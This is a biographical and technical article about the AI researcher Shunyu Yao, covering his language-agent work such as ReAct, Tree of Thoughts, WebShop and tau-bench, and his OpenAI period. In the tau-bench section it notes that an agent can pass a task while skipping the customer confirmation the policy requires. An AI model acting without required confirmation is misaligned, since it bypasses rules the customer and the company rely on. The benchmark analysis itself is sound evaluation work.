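# Shunyu Yao (姚顺雨): from Tsinghua and Princeton to OpenAI and Tencent

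## The two researchers named Shunyu Yao, and the computer scientist's education at Tsinghua

Shunyu Yao (姚顺雨) is a Chinese computer scientist and, since December 2025, the chief AI scientist of Tencent, the Shenzhen company that makes the messaging app WeChat. He is best known for research on language agents, AI systems in which a language model chooses an action, such as running a web search, and uses the result to choose what to do next. He reports to Tencent's president, Martin Lau. Since July 2026 he has also managed a single department for the company's language models and its multimodal models, which handle images and other media as well as text, according to *54岁的马化腾旁边坐着28岁的姚顺雨，一个27岁创办腾讯，一个27岁入职* (2026), an article in the newspaper China Fund News (中国基金报).

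Yao comes from Hefei, the capital of Anhui province. He studied computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing from 2015 to 2019 and spent time at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018. He then did a doctorate at Princeton, where he and his colleagues wrote the papers on agents for which he became known. He finished in 2024 and joined OpenAI. The Chinese outlet ZFinance's *独家｜腾讯混元多模态迎来新负责人，OpenAI田永龙将加盟* (2026) dates his departure from OpenAI to September 2025. Tencent announced his appointment three months later.

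Another AI researcher, 姚顺宇, has the same name in English. He trained as a physicist, was in the same year at Tsinghua, also left an American AI company in September 2025, and now works at Google DeepMind. Readers often mix the two up, as do some databases of papers.

### Language models, agents, rewards and benchmarks

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the beginning of a passage, it estimates which fragment of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. With enough training, it can answer questions, write and reason in words. But on its own it cannot look anything up or change anything outside the conversation. In *Research Statement*, a summary of his doctoral work, Yao points out that even the largest models of the time had limited knowledge and "hallucinated", meaning they stated falsehoods as facts.

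A language agent puts such a model in a loop. A program gives the model a task and a description of the current situation, such as the text of a web page. The model writes an action, such as a search query or a click. The program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next action. *Language Agents*, a 2024 tutorial by Su, Yang and colleagues, including Yao, defines these agents by their ability to follow instructions in ordinary language across many tasks. Yao's 2024 Princeton dissertation, also titled *Language Agents*, instead emphasizes models that reason in order to act.

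Agents existed long before useful language models. In *Language Agents*, the slides for his doctoral defence, Yao contrasts agents built on language models with two older kinds. Experts write the behaviour of rule-based agents by hand, which can take millions of lines. Reinforcement learning instead trains an agent by trial and reward, making actions that lead to higher reward more likely. This could take millions of training iterations, and the resulting agent usually did not carry over to a new task. The problem gets worse when the agent acts through language. A program that plays Atari video games picks from a few dozen fixed moves at most, whereas a web agent can type billions of different queries, almost all of them useless. A language model has at least been trained on enough text to pick out the sensible ones.

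AI companies still use reinforcement learning, now to train the language models themselves, and the physicist did this kind of work at Anthropic.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. In the research statement, Yao complains that benchmarks for agents had trouble being both practical and scalable. Tasks that involve people or robots resemble useful work, but collecting and scoring attempts is slow. Games are easy to score, but skill at them transfers poorly to other tasks. He therefore looked for real tasks where a program can check success by the outcome alone, for example by checking whether a shopping agent bought a product that fits the request.

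### Two careers under one name

The Chinese names differ only in the last character, which is 雨 ("rain") in one and 宇 ("universe") in the other. Both characters are pronounced yǔ, so the names sound the same and are spelled the same in the Latin alphabet.

Both men started at Tsinghua in 2015, left for American doctorates in 2019, finished in 2024 and joined a leading AI company within months. They have known each other since they were undergraduates. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Zhang Xiaojun, available in machine-translated English as Sozai's *Yao Shunyu*, the physicist said the biggest difference between them is that his friend has done computer science from the start, while he came to it halfway. He also gave a minor reason why people confuse them, which is that people associate Stanford with computer science and Princeton with physics, but he went to Stanford and his friend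 went to Princeton.

| | 姚顺雨, the computer scientist | 姚顺宇, the physicist |
|---|---|---|
| First degree (Tsinghua, 2015–2019) | Computer science, in the Yao Class | Physics |
| Doctorate (2019–2024) | Computer science, Princeton | Theoretical and mathematical physics, Stanford |
| Employers | OpenAI, 2024 to September 2025; Tencent, from December 2025 | University of California, Berkeley, September 2024; Anthropic, October 2024 to September 2025; Google DeepMind, from September 2025 |
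| Personal site | GitHub Pages, user name "ysymyth" | GitHub Pages, user name "alfredyao" |
| Best-known work | ReAct and Tree of Thoughts, two methods for getting language models to reason and act | The non-Hermitian skin effect in physics; reinforcement learning for Anthropic's Claude models |

The dates in the right-hand column come from the physicist Yao's online CV. As an undergraduate he worked with the Tsinghua theorist Zhong Wang on materials and other systems that exchange energy or particles with their surroundings. Their 2018 papers in *Physical Review Letters* include their work on the skin effect. In some of these systems, a large share of the possible wave states pile up at the edge, although ordinary theory predicts that they spread throughout the system. That year he also won Tsinghua's highest undergraduate award, which went to ten students out of more than 3,000. At Stanford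 he turned to quantum chaos and black holes, under Douglas Stanford and Stephen Shenker. He said in the interview that he quit his Berkeley postdoc after two weeks to join Anthropic.

Press accounts tend to inflate what the physicist Yao did at Anthropic. 冯 (2026), in *投资人开始堵姚顺宇*, an article about investors' interest in him, says he was responsible for the "framework" of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On his own site, Yao says only that his research on coding and tool use in large-scale reinforcement learning went into Claude 3.7, and that his work on numerical control and basic algorithm design went into the Claude 4 family. 冯 reports that Yao attributed 40% of his decision to leave to a fundamental disagreement over values and 60% to internal matters that he could not discuss. Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics) (姚顺宇)* (2026), a profile in a directory of Chinese AI researchers, says the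 disagreement was over Anthropic's stance towards China.

He was still at DeepMind in early November 2026, though he had said in an interview earlier that year that he would not stay at Google for long. A rumour then spread that he was preparing a company, valued at $2 billion, to work on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. On 3 November he told the Shanghai news outlet The Paper that he had founded no company, still worked at DeepMind and had no idea where the story came from, according to *传姚顺宇筹备20亿美元RSI公司，本人回应来了* (2026) on the news site Ifeng (凤凰网科技).

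### Telling which Yao a paper or news story means

In Chinese, the last character of the name distinguishes the two researchers, provided that the writer typed the right one. In English, the employer is the best guide. The computer scientist, who also goes by Vinces Yao, has worked at OpenAI and Tencent, while the physicist has worked at Anthropic and Google. The computer scientist is also the one who claimed, in a 2025 essay, that AI has entered its "second half". When Zhang asked the physicist about the claim, he answered that the definition had never been particularly clear to him.

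A paper's co-authors are a more reliable guide to which Yao wrote it than its subject is. Karthik Narasimhan, the computer scientist's doctoral adviser, co-wrote every joint paper that Yao selected for his personal page, and most of these appeared at machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR. The physicist published mainly in *Physical Review Letters* and the *Journal of High Energy Physics*, first with Wang and later with Stanford, Shenker and other theorists.

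Telling the two researchers' papers apart by subject can fail badly. *Physics3D*, a 2024 paper that uses video-generating AI to learn the physical properties of three-dimensional objects, is almost certainly the physicist's, whose CV lists it. The computer scientist's profile on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and papers, also lists it, which looks plausible because his first research was on computer vision. But a researcher's own CV is better evidence than a profile on a hosting site. The computer scientist's own page, updated two months after the paper came out, leaves it out, though this proves little by itself because the page shows only selected papers.

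### From Hefei to the Yao Class

Sources disagree on the computer scientist's birth year. China Fund News, Yu's *Ex-OpenAI researcher makes first public appearance since joining Tencent* (2026) and DoNews' press profile *执掌腾讯AI的姚顺雨，坐到了马化腾旁边* (2026) give 1998, while 冯 gives 1997. ZFinance calls him 28 in September 2025, which would put his birth no later than September 1997. Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (姚顺雨)* (2026) gives both years on the same page.

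The evidence slightly favors 1998 over 1997 as the computer scientist's birth year. More outlets give 1998. 冯 writes that he was "also" born in 1997, but that article is mainly about the physicist, whose birth year may have been mistakenly given to both men. Neither the computer scientist's dissertation nor his personal page gives a date of birth, and the newspapers may well be copying each other.

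The account of his entry to Tsinghua is similarly weak because it rests only on press reports. DoNews reports that he attended Hefei No. 1 High School and scored 704 points in the 2015 national university entrance examination, third among science candidates in Anhui. It credits a business-data service that had compiled the details from the media. 冯 says only that he scored above 700, and nothing contradicts the more specific figures.

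He entered the Yao Class, a selective undergraduate programme in computer science. It is named after Andrew Yao (姚期智), not either Shunyu Yao. Andrew Yao is a theorist who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2000 and came to Tsinghua in 2004 after eighteen years as a professor at Princeton. He founded the class in 2005 and drew on his teaching at MIT, Stanford and Princeton to design it, according to the university's admissions guide, 清华大学 (2023). All the core courses are taught in English.

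According to an earlier guide from 清华大学 (2022), students enter the programme through science olympiads, a second round of selection and other routes. They spend two years on the foundations of computer science and two on specialised subjects, including theory, security, machine intelligence, computational biology and quantum information. Both guides are from after Yao's time there, so details may have differed in 2015.

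清华大学's *计算机科学实验班（姚班）人工智能学堂班（智班）报考指南2019* (2019), in which former students describe the class, is the source closest in time to Shunyu Yao's years at Tsinghua. It is recruitment material and has a promotional tone, but some of the details are concrete. Tiancheng Lou, from the first cohort, recalls MIT textbooks and several courses taught by Andrew Yao in person. Danqi Chen, who entered in 2008, says that the theory courses were comparable in difficulty to graduate courses abroad and that homework counted for a great deal. Chen later became a professor at Princeton and sat on the committee for Shunyu Yao's general examination there.

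### Computer vision at MIT

Yao worked on computer vision before language. In the acknowledgements of his dissertation, he recalls that as a visiting undergraduate at MIT in 2018, he was trying out the field and had no clear idea of what to work on or where to study afterwards. He thanks "Jiajun" for starting his research career, referring to Jiajun Wu, a graduate of the Yao Class and a co-author of his earliest papers.

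DoNews reports that Yao studied under Wu in the Yao Class, and separately mentions the MIT exchange as a chance to broaden his horizons. The dates do not fit this account very well. According to Tsinghua University, Wu graduated from the class in 2014, the year before Yao arrived, and completed a doctorate at MIT in 2019. Wu was therefore an MIT doctoral student throughout Yao's time at Tsinghua, and their joint work most likely came through Yao's connection with MIT.

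Two papers came out of it, both listed in Yao's research statement. The first, *3D-Aware Scene Manipulation via Inverse Graphics*, appeared at NeurIPS in 2018, and Yao was the first of its seven authors. Computer graphics turns a description of the objects in a scene and their positions into a picture. Inverse graphics recovers the description from the picture, so that a user can move an object in the description and generate a new, consistent image. Yao's co-authors included Wu, Jun-Yan Zhu and the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, whom Yao calls the first "academic grandmaster figure" in his life.

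The second paper appeared in 2019, with Kevin Smith as first author and Yao as third. It models the surprise people feel when something violates their intuitive physics, the everyday sense of how objects behave. Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist known for studying what infants understand about objects, was also an author.

In his dissertation, Yao credits a friend, Kexin Yi, for his move from vision to language. During the MIT visit, Yi opened Karthik Narasimhan's web page and told Yao that "this text game thing is very interesting". Text games are computer games in which the player reads a description of a scene and types commands in reply. Yi added that Princeton was not very strong in AI yet but was recruiting great young people. The press version is again tidier than Yao's own. DoNews writes that he judged language processing to have more potential than vision and changed course decisively.

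Yao followed the advice but did not go directly into Narasimhan's group. He writes that Narasimhan did not admit him, and guesses it was "Jia" or "Olga" or both, probably meaning Jia Deng and Olga Russakovsky, who work on computer vision at Princeton. He arrived in 2019 with no experience in Narasimhan's fields and, by his own account, still unsure what to do.

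## Doctoral research at Princeton: building language agents and testing them, 2019–2024

When Yao reached Princeton in 2019, he suggested to Karthik Narasimhan that GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had released that year, looked promising and "should just solve text games". In his dissertation, Yao recalls that Narasimhan answered "Sure", and Narasimhan became his adviser. Text games also suited reinforcement learning, because the player earns points for major progress.

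### From text games to a dissertation on language agents

The game Zork1 recognises 697 words, which allows more than 200 billion four-word commands. Earlier agents relied on hand-written rules or on a list of valid commands supplied by the game. In 2020, Yao (first author), Rohan Rao, Matthew Hausknecht and Narasimhan published a paper on CALM, a system that used GPT-2 to narrow the choice instead. They trained GPT-2 on records of people playing so that it could suggest plausible next commands, and a reinforcement learning agent then learned which suggestions earned points. Across 28 games that GPT-2 had not trained on, CALM reached an average normalised score of 9.4%, against 5.6% for the best earlier agent that did not use the list. GPT-2 without the reinforcement learning scored 1.8%.

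A follow-up experiment cast doubt on what the reinforcement learning part had learned. Yao and his colleagues replaced every description and command with a hash, a code that is always the same for the same text but carries none of its meaning. The agent's average score across 12 games rose slightly, from 21% to 25%. The agent had apparently been memorising the games, using the text only as labels.

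The result added to Yao's doubts about games as benchmarks. It also led him to argue that an agent should reason in words before acting, as a person does when guessing that something may be under a rug. The three parts of his dissertation cover benchmarks built on real websites and code, methods for reasoning agents, and a general framework. Yao notes in the acknowledgements that Zork1 is still unsolved. Princeton University (2024) announced the defence for 2 May 2024, with Narasimhan, Tom Griffiths and Benjamin Eysenbach as examiners.

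### WebShop: shopping as a test

Yao and Howard Chen were joint first authors of the first of these benchmarks, *WebShop* (2022). They and their colleagues built a simulated shopping site with 1.18 million real products from Amazon, and paid crowd workers to write 12,087 shopping requests. The agent has to search, open product pages, pick options such as size or colour, and buy something.

A program scores the purchase by the share of the requested conditions it meets. One request is for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than $90. It has four conditions, made up of two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price limit. An agent that buys waterproof black-and-blue sneakers with hard soles for $80 meets three of them and earns 0.75. The program also multiplies the result by a factor for the type of product, which lowers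 the reward if the agent buys, for example, butter that has the same labels as the plant-based meat requested. Only a score of 1 counts as a success.

The best trained models succeeded on about 29% of requests, and the best human shoppers on about 59%. A simple rule of searching for the exact text of the request and buying the first result succeeded on 9.6%.

### ReAct: thought, action, observation

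Yao's best-known method, ReAct, came out of an internship at Google. He was the first of seven authors on the paper, most of them at Google. Researchers then mostly studied reasoning and acting separately. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer but cannot look anything up, so a false claim in an early step spoils the rest. Other systems had models choose actions with little or no written reasoning. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) let the model do both in one stream of text. Formally, it enlarged the agent's set of possible actions to include any piece of language. Such a "thought" changes nothing in the outside world, but it stays in the model's input and so affects what the model writes next.

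The method needs no training. The researchers wrote a few examples by hand, put them in front of the new task and had PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, continue in the same pattern. One of these examples asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into. It goes like this:

1. The opening thought is a plan: look up the orogeny, find the area, then find its elevation. The action is a Wikipedia search for "Colorado orogeny", and the observation is the start of the article, which does not mention an eastern sector.
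2. The next thought notes the gap. The action looks for "eastern sector" within the article and returns a sentence naming the High Plains.
3. A search for "High Plains" returns only a notice that the name refers to two different regions.
4. The following thought corrects the search to "High Plains (United States)", which returns an elevation of 1,800 to 7,000 feet.
5. The last thought concludes that this is the answer, and the action submits it.

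On questions of this kind, from a benchmark called HotpotQA, ReAct was not clearly better than reasoning alone. It got 27.4% right, against 29.4% for chain-of-thought prompting. In samples of wrong answers, the researchers attributed 56% of the chain-of-thought failures to invented facts, and none of ReAct's. Faulty reasoning accounted for 16% of the chain-of-thought failures and 47% of ReAct's, often because the agent kept repeating the same step. A combination that switched between ReAct and a majority vote over many chains of thought did best, at 35.1%.

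The gains were much larger on tasks that require many actions. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated household, with goals such as examining a sheet of paper under a desk lamp.

| Method | ALFWorld, success rate | WebShop, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 71% | 40.0% |
| Same examples with the thoughts removed | 45% | 30.1% |
| Imitation learning (training on human or expert records) | 37% | 29.1% |
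| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | not tested | 28.7% |

The ALFWorld figures are for the best of several runs. ReAct averaged 57% over six sets of examples, and even its lowest score, 48%, was higher than the best results of the other two methods. The imitation learner had been trained on about 100,000 expert records for each type of task, whereas ReAct was given two examples.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for these gains, attributing success on tasks such as ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the examples and the test task. In its experiments, small changes, such as using synonyms in the examples, can hurt performance. The ReAct examples did come from the same type of task as the test, so the resemblance may well have been necessary. But it seems unlikely to explain all of the gains, because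 the version without thoughts used the same examples and did far worse.

### Training smaller models on ReAct records

A developer can also train a model on records of successful ReAct runs. In the original paper, after training on 3,000 such records from HotpotQA, a version of PaLM with 8 billion parameters did better than the 62-billion-parameter version did with any of the prompting methods. The dissertation describes a later variant, FireAct, in which a large model such as GPT-4 generates the records for a smaller one.

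In a closed talk at Tsinghua on 18 November 2026, Yao said that late in his doctorate he had trained LLaMA 13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, on ReAct records. The results were very poor, and for a while he doubted his own judgement as a researcher. He later realised that the model's size might have been an important factor. 董道力 (2026), in *姚顺雨在混元的取舍*, reports this from notes taken at the talk, so the details are second-hand. Yao concluded that a method can fail on a small model without being wrong, and that success on a small model may not carry over to a large one. Size alone can't easily explain the setback, because the even smaller PaLM model did learn from such records. Differences in the underlying models or in the tasks may also have mattered.

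### Tree of Thoughts, Reflexion and CoALA

A ReAct agent follows a single line of reasoning and has no systematic way to go back if it starts badly. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu et al., 2023) addressed this by adding a search procedure. Yao was again the first of seven authors, who now included the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths. Griffiths pointed Yao to work from the 1950s that treated problem solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions.

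In the Game of 24, the player must combine four numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24, using each number once. The researchers treated each equation as one step. For the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, GPT-4 proposes several first equations, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. A separate prompt then has GPT-4 rate whether the remaining numbers can make 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". GPT-4 may try a few sums, or judge that numbers like 1, 2 and 3 are too small. The program collects three ratings for each candidate, keeps the best five and has GPT-4 extend those. In this example, 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. For crosswords, the program instead pursues the most promising option until GPT-4 rates it hopeless, then returns to the previous choice.

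On 100 fairly hard puzzles, Tree of Thoughts solved 74%, and ordinary chain-of-thought prompting solved 4%. About 60% of the chain-of-thought attempts made the puzzle unsolvable with their first equation, which explains why rating early steps helps so much. The comparison is uneven, however, because the search calls the model many times per puzzle. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a survey of such techniques, notes the method's heavy use of computing. A fairer baseline gives chain-of-thought prompting 100 attempts per puzzle and counts the puzzle as solved if any attempt is correct. This baseline solved 49%, which closes much of the gap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still teaches the method with the same puzzle.

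Reflexion lets an agent learn from failure without changing the model's parameters. Noah Shinn led the work, and Yao was the last of six authors. After a failed attempt, a language model writes a short note on what went wrong, and the agent reads it before trying again. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) found in *Reflexion* that a ReAct agent with these notes completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over repeated attempts, while one without notes stopped improving after six or seven attempts. Reflexion also scored 91% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. Developers still use both ReAct and Reflexion, and *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) combines them in an agent for controlling a house.

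By mid-2023 there were many such agents, and researchers described them in incompatible terms. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common framework, CoALA. Theodore Sumers and Yao contributed equally and tossed a coin for the order of their names. CoALA draws on older programs that modelled human thinking, and describes an agent by its memory, its possible actions and how it chooses among them. Memory includes a working store for the current task and long-term stores for facts, past experiences and skills. Actions can be external, like clicking a link, or internal, like reasoning or saving a note. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) calls CoALA the standard reference on agent memory but criticises it for not having separate rules for updating facts and experiences. It argues that a fact should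 stand until better evidence replaces it, whereas most experiences should fade.

### SWE-bench and SWE-agent: repairing real software

Yao had a smaller part in *SWE-bench*, which became the best known of the group's benchmarks. Carlos Jimenez and John Yang led the work, and Yao was the fourth of seven authors. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 proposed code changes in 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They kept 2,294 that fixed a reported problem and included tests to confirm the fix.

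The model receives the problem report and the project's code, which averages 438,000 lines, and must write a fix. A program applies the fix and runs the tests. Each problem has at least one test that fails before the human fix and passes after it, and a median of 51 further tests that check that the rest of the software still works. Any fix that passes the tests counts, even if it is very different from the human one.

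Claude 2, the best model in the original 2023 experiments, solved 1.96%. When the researchers gave it exactly the files that the human programmer had changed, it solved only 4.8%. These models received a selection of files and wrote a fix in one go. They couldn't explore the code or run anything, as an agent could.

*SWE-agent* (2024), also led by Yang and Jimenez, with Yao fifth of seven authors, gave the model a way to do both. Its main idea was an "agent-computer interface", a set of commands for browsing, editing and running code designed for a language model to use. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) credits the project with showing that a well-designed interface makes a significant difference. It also argues that such interfaces are a stopgap and developers should redesign software itself for agents.

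### τ-bench: following rules, and doing so every time

Yao published another benchmark, *τ-bench*, in June 2024, a month after his defence, so it is not part of his dissertation. He was the first of four authors and did the work as an intern at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. Unlike the earlier benchmarks, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent can deal with a person who reveals information bit by bit and whether it obeys a company's rules.

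The agent plays a customer-service representative for a shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). It has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save.

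The researchers wrote each task so that only one final state of the database is correct. To pass, an agent must leave the database in that state and give the customer any required information, such as the two amounts in the example. A program checks both, which makes scoring fast and objective, but it can miss misconduct along the way. An agent still passes if it issues the right return without asking the customer to confirm it, even though this breaks the policy.

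GPT-4o, the best model tested, succeeded on 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. To see whether it was using the policy, the researchers removed it. The success rate fell by only 4.4 percentage points in the shop, where a model can rely largely on common sense, but by 22.4 points in the airline, where baggage allowances and other rules are more arbitrary.

The experiments are also relevant to the dispute over ReAct. Agents that wrote out thoughts did better than otherwise identical agents that did not, even when neither had examples to copy. But models that used their built-in format for calling tools did better still, and giving them a way to record thoughts did not help.

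A company needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time, and an average success rate does not measure that consistency. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. For a task with c successes in n attempts, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(c, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of c. With 8 successes in 10 attempts, pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%. The older measure pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass@2 for the same results is 98%.

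GPT-4o's pass^8 on the shop tasks, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row on the same task, was under 25%. That is still far higher than the 2% or so (0.61^8) it would have scored with a 61% chance of success on every task, because tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that always solved 24% of the tasks and succeeded 49% of the time on the others would also average 61%, but its pass^8 would be about 24%, almost all of it from the easy tasks. The real spread is more gradual. When the researchers ran each shop task at least 40 times with a related model, GPT-4 Turbo, the success rates covered a wide range. So the agent was dependable on some requests, but on the harder ones a customer's chances were well below the 61% average.

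### SWE-bench and τ-bench in 2026

The first scores on both benchmarks describe models that companies have long since replaced. Researchers have also revised the tests. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) explains that some SWE-bench tasks had vague problem descriptions, or tests so specific that they could reject a valid fix. OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team on a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified. τ-bench also has a successor, τ²-bench. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), it adds telephone support tasks in which the customer can use tools too, such as changing a setting on their own phone.

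By 2026, other groups were building broader tests along the same lines. *CUA-SWE* (2026) requires an agent to write code and then operate the resulting program on screen. *T1-Bench* (2026) keeps τ-bench's combination of simulated customer, tools and company policy, and extends it to tasks that span several kinds of service. In November 2026, Yao's team at Tencent said it had left some common benchmarks out of its results because they were old and close to saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the tests to separate them. The team did not say whether SWE-bench or τ-bench was among the benchmarks it left out.

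## OpenAI and the essay "The Second Half", 2024–2025

Yao defended his dissertation in May 2024 and joined OpenAI within a few months. A Tech Buzz China profile gives both June and August 2024 as his joining date. His personal page, as last updated that August, reads "I am a researcher at OpenAI" and "I study agents", which fits either month.

In an interview published on 25 September 2024, which Tech Buzz China quotes, Yao said he chose OpenAI because it had the world's best models and infrastructure, some established research directions and many strong researchers. He thought these could help him explore "the next fundamental breakthrough". He also compared life's major decisions, such as buying a home or choosing a job, to a text game, because the options are so open-ended.

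A year later, in a three-hour interview with Zhang Xiaojun published on 11 September 2025, he described his long-standing wish to work on agents as "non-consensus". He also said that language was more fundamental than other things because people invented it to generalise.

Interest in agents had already grown by the time he arrived. The hosts of the podcast Latent Space, who interviewed Yao in September 2024, took the hiring of Yao and of Noam Brown, a researcher known for game-playing AI, as a sign that OpenAI wanted to combine tool use with searches like those in Tree of Thoughts. This was a guess, though OpenAI did release two agents in early 2025 and credited Yao on both.

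### Yao's part in Operator and Deep Research

The first of these agents, Operator, used a web browser on a person's behalf. According to *Introducing Operator* (2025), OpenAI released it on 23 January 2025 as a preview for American Pro subscribers. Its model, Computer-Using Agent, received screenshots and responded by clicking, scrolling and typing, so websites did not need a special interface for programs. The model combined GPT-4o's vision with reasoning trained through reinforcement learning. Operator was supposed to ask for approval before placing an order and to hand control back to the user for passwords and payment details. It struggled with slideshows and calendars.

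Deep Research followed on 2 February. It spends 5 to 30 minutes searching and reading, then writes a report with citations. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) explains that the company trained a version of its reasoning model o3 on hard browsing tasks, again with reinforcement learning, and that the model learned to plan a search and backtrack. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects, it scored 26.6%. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1 scored 9.1%, but Deep Research could browse the web and run code. OpenAI admitted that Deep Research sometimes made up facts and had trouble telling authoritative information from rumours.

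OpenAI credits Yao as a core contributor to both Operator and Deep Research, but not as a lead on either. For Operator, he is one of 18 people listed under "Core", separately from six "foundational research contributors". Hyeonwoo Noh and Reiichiro Nakano led the research overall. For Deep Research, he is one of 13 core research contributors, listed after research leads Isa Fulford and Zhiqing Sun and nine foundational contributors. The lists don't show what each person did.

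Tech Buzz China does call him that. Innovators Under 35's award profile, *Shunyu Yao*, goes further and credits him with "driving breakthroughs in general system operations and knowledge-intensive applications". This presumably refers to the two OpenAI products, in which case it gives too much credit to one member of a large team. On a later version of his own page, Yao listed both systems among his selected work but gave their author as "OpenAI".

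### Why methods used to matter more than tasks

Yao published *The Second Half*, his best-known essay, on his personal site in April 2025. It was out by April 14, when Hacker News users discussed it. He based it on talks he gave at Stanford and Columbia, and used Deep Research to write a draft from his slides.

"The Second Half" divides the history of AI in two. In the first half, researchers invented a training method or a model, showed that it improved scores on a benchmark, then made a harder benchmark and started again. The methods got most of the recognition, and Yao uses citation counts as evidence. The paper that introduced the Transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, had more than 160,000 citations. The report on its main benchmark, a translation task from 2014, had about 1,300. Even ImageNet, perhaps the most influential benchmark, had less than a third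 of the citations of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that became famous for its results on that benchmark.

He thinks this made sense at the time. Inventing a method took real insight, whereas a benchmark could often just copy something people already did, like translating or playing chess. A good method was also useful far beyond the task on which its inventors had first tested it. (Citation counts can't show whether AlexNet would have had the same influence without ImageNet, but nothing later in the essay depends on that.)

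### The recipe: prior knowledge, environment, algorithm

According to Yao, the first half ended because "RL finally generalizes". A single recipe now works for software engineering, creative writing, olympiad mathematics and operating a computer. Its ingredients are pre-training on a huge amount of text, scale in data and computing power, and reasoning combined with acting.

To explain why it works, he divides reinforcement learning into three parts: the algorithm, which is the rule by which the agent learns from reward; the environment, which is the world the agent acts in and the actions available to it; and the priors, which are what the agent knows before this training starts. Researchers had spent decades on algorithms and usually started each agent with no prior knowledge.

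OpenAI initially planned to improve the environments. It built Gym, a standard collection of games for training agents, and then tried to turn the internet and the computer into a game. Reinforcement learning did well at the video game Dota and controlling a robotic hand, but it never came close to mastering the web, and an agent trained in one domain did not work in another. Yao concludes that the missing component was prior knowledge, which language models later acquired from text without reinforcement learning.

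Prior knowledge alone was not enough either. Yao had found that CALM, his text-game agent built on GPT-2, needed millions of training steps for a single game and could not transfer what it learned to a new one. People can play a new game reasonably well at once. Yao's explanation is that people can think as well as take actions such as "open chest 3 with key 1". They can think that the dungeon is dangerous, that they need a weapon and that one may be in a locked chest. So he added thoughts to the agent's possible actions, which is the idea behind ReAct.

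By the usual logic of reinforcement learning, this should make things worse. Yao imagines two boxes, one of which contains $1 million. A blind choice is worth $500,000 on average. Adding 98 empty boxes reduces that to $10,000, and adding infinitely many reduces it to nothing. Thoughts are like the empty boxes, since there are infinitely many and none changes the outside world.

Yao answers that a language model does not choose blindly, because its training text contained similar "boxes", and opening the right ones prepares it to choose the box with the money. He calls this an intuitive explanation and apologises for not fully making sense of the matter. The analogy also exaggerates the harm of a useless thought. A player who picks an empty box loses the million, but an agent that writes a useless thought loses only some computing time and can still act afterwards. An agent without prior knowledge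 of language would struggle, though, because nearly every string of words it tried would be nonsense.

Yao therefore argued that, given good priors and an environment in which the agent can reason, the algorithm "might be the most trivial part", and that the field had its priorities backwards.

Some commenters in the Hacker News discussion thought Yao was overstating the results. One disputed that OpenAI had "solved" Dota, saying its system played a restricted version of the game against professionals who had no time to study it. Another broadly agreed with the essay but questioned how far the recipe would extend beyond mathematics and coding. A third replied that feedback in robotics, a possible next step, is orders of magnitude slower. Yao also wrote that AI had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a few months before systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind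 did so on the full contest in July 2025.

### The utility problem

With such a recipe, the old cycle stops being worthwhile. Yao writes that a researcher's new method for a particular task might improve the score by 5%, while OpenAI's next reasoning model improves it by 30% without anyone targeting that task. Harder benchmarks only delay this, and each delay is shorter than the last.

Yao writes that AI has beaten champions at chess and Go and most people at law exams and university entrance exams, but "the world hasn't changed much, at least judged by economics and GDP". He calls this the utility problem and considers it the most important problem in AI. He suggests that the root cause "might be deceptively simple": researchers test AI in conditions that differ from those in which people would use it.

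In most tests, the agent receives a task, works alone and gets a score, but real work involves interacting with people throughout. A customer, for example, usually exchanges several messages with customer service instead of sending one long message and waiting ten minutes for a complete answer. Yao mentions two benchmarks that include this kind of interaction: Chatbot Arena, in which people compare the answers of different chatbots, and his own τ-bench, which uses a simulated customer.

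The other assumption is that tasks are independent. A researcher with 500 test tasks runs each one from a fresh start and averages the results. But a Google engineer gets better at fixing the company's code as she gets to know it, while an agent gains no such familiarity from fixing many problems in the same project. Yao writes that methods for long-term memory exist, but academic researchers lack the benchmarks to justify them.

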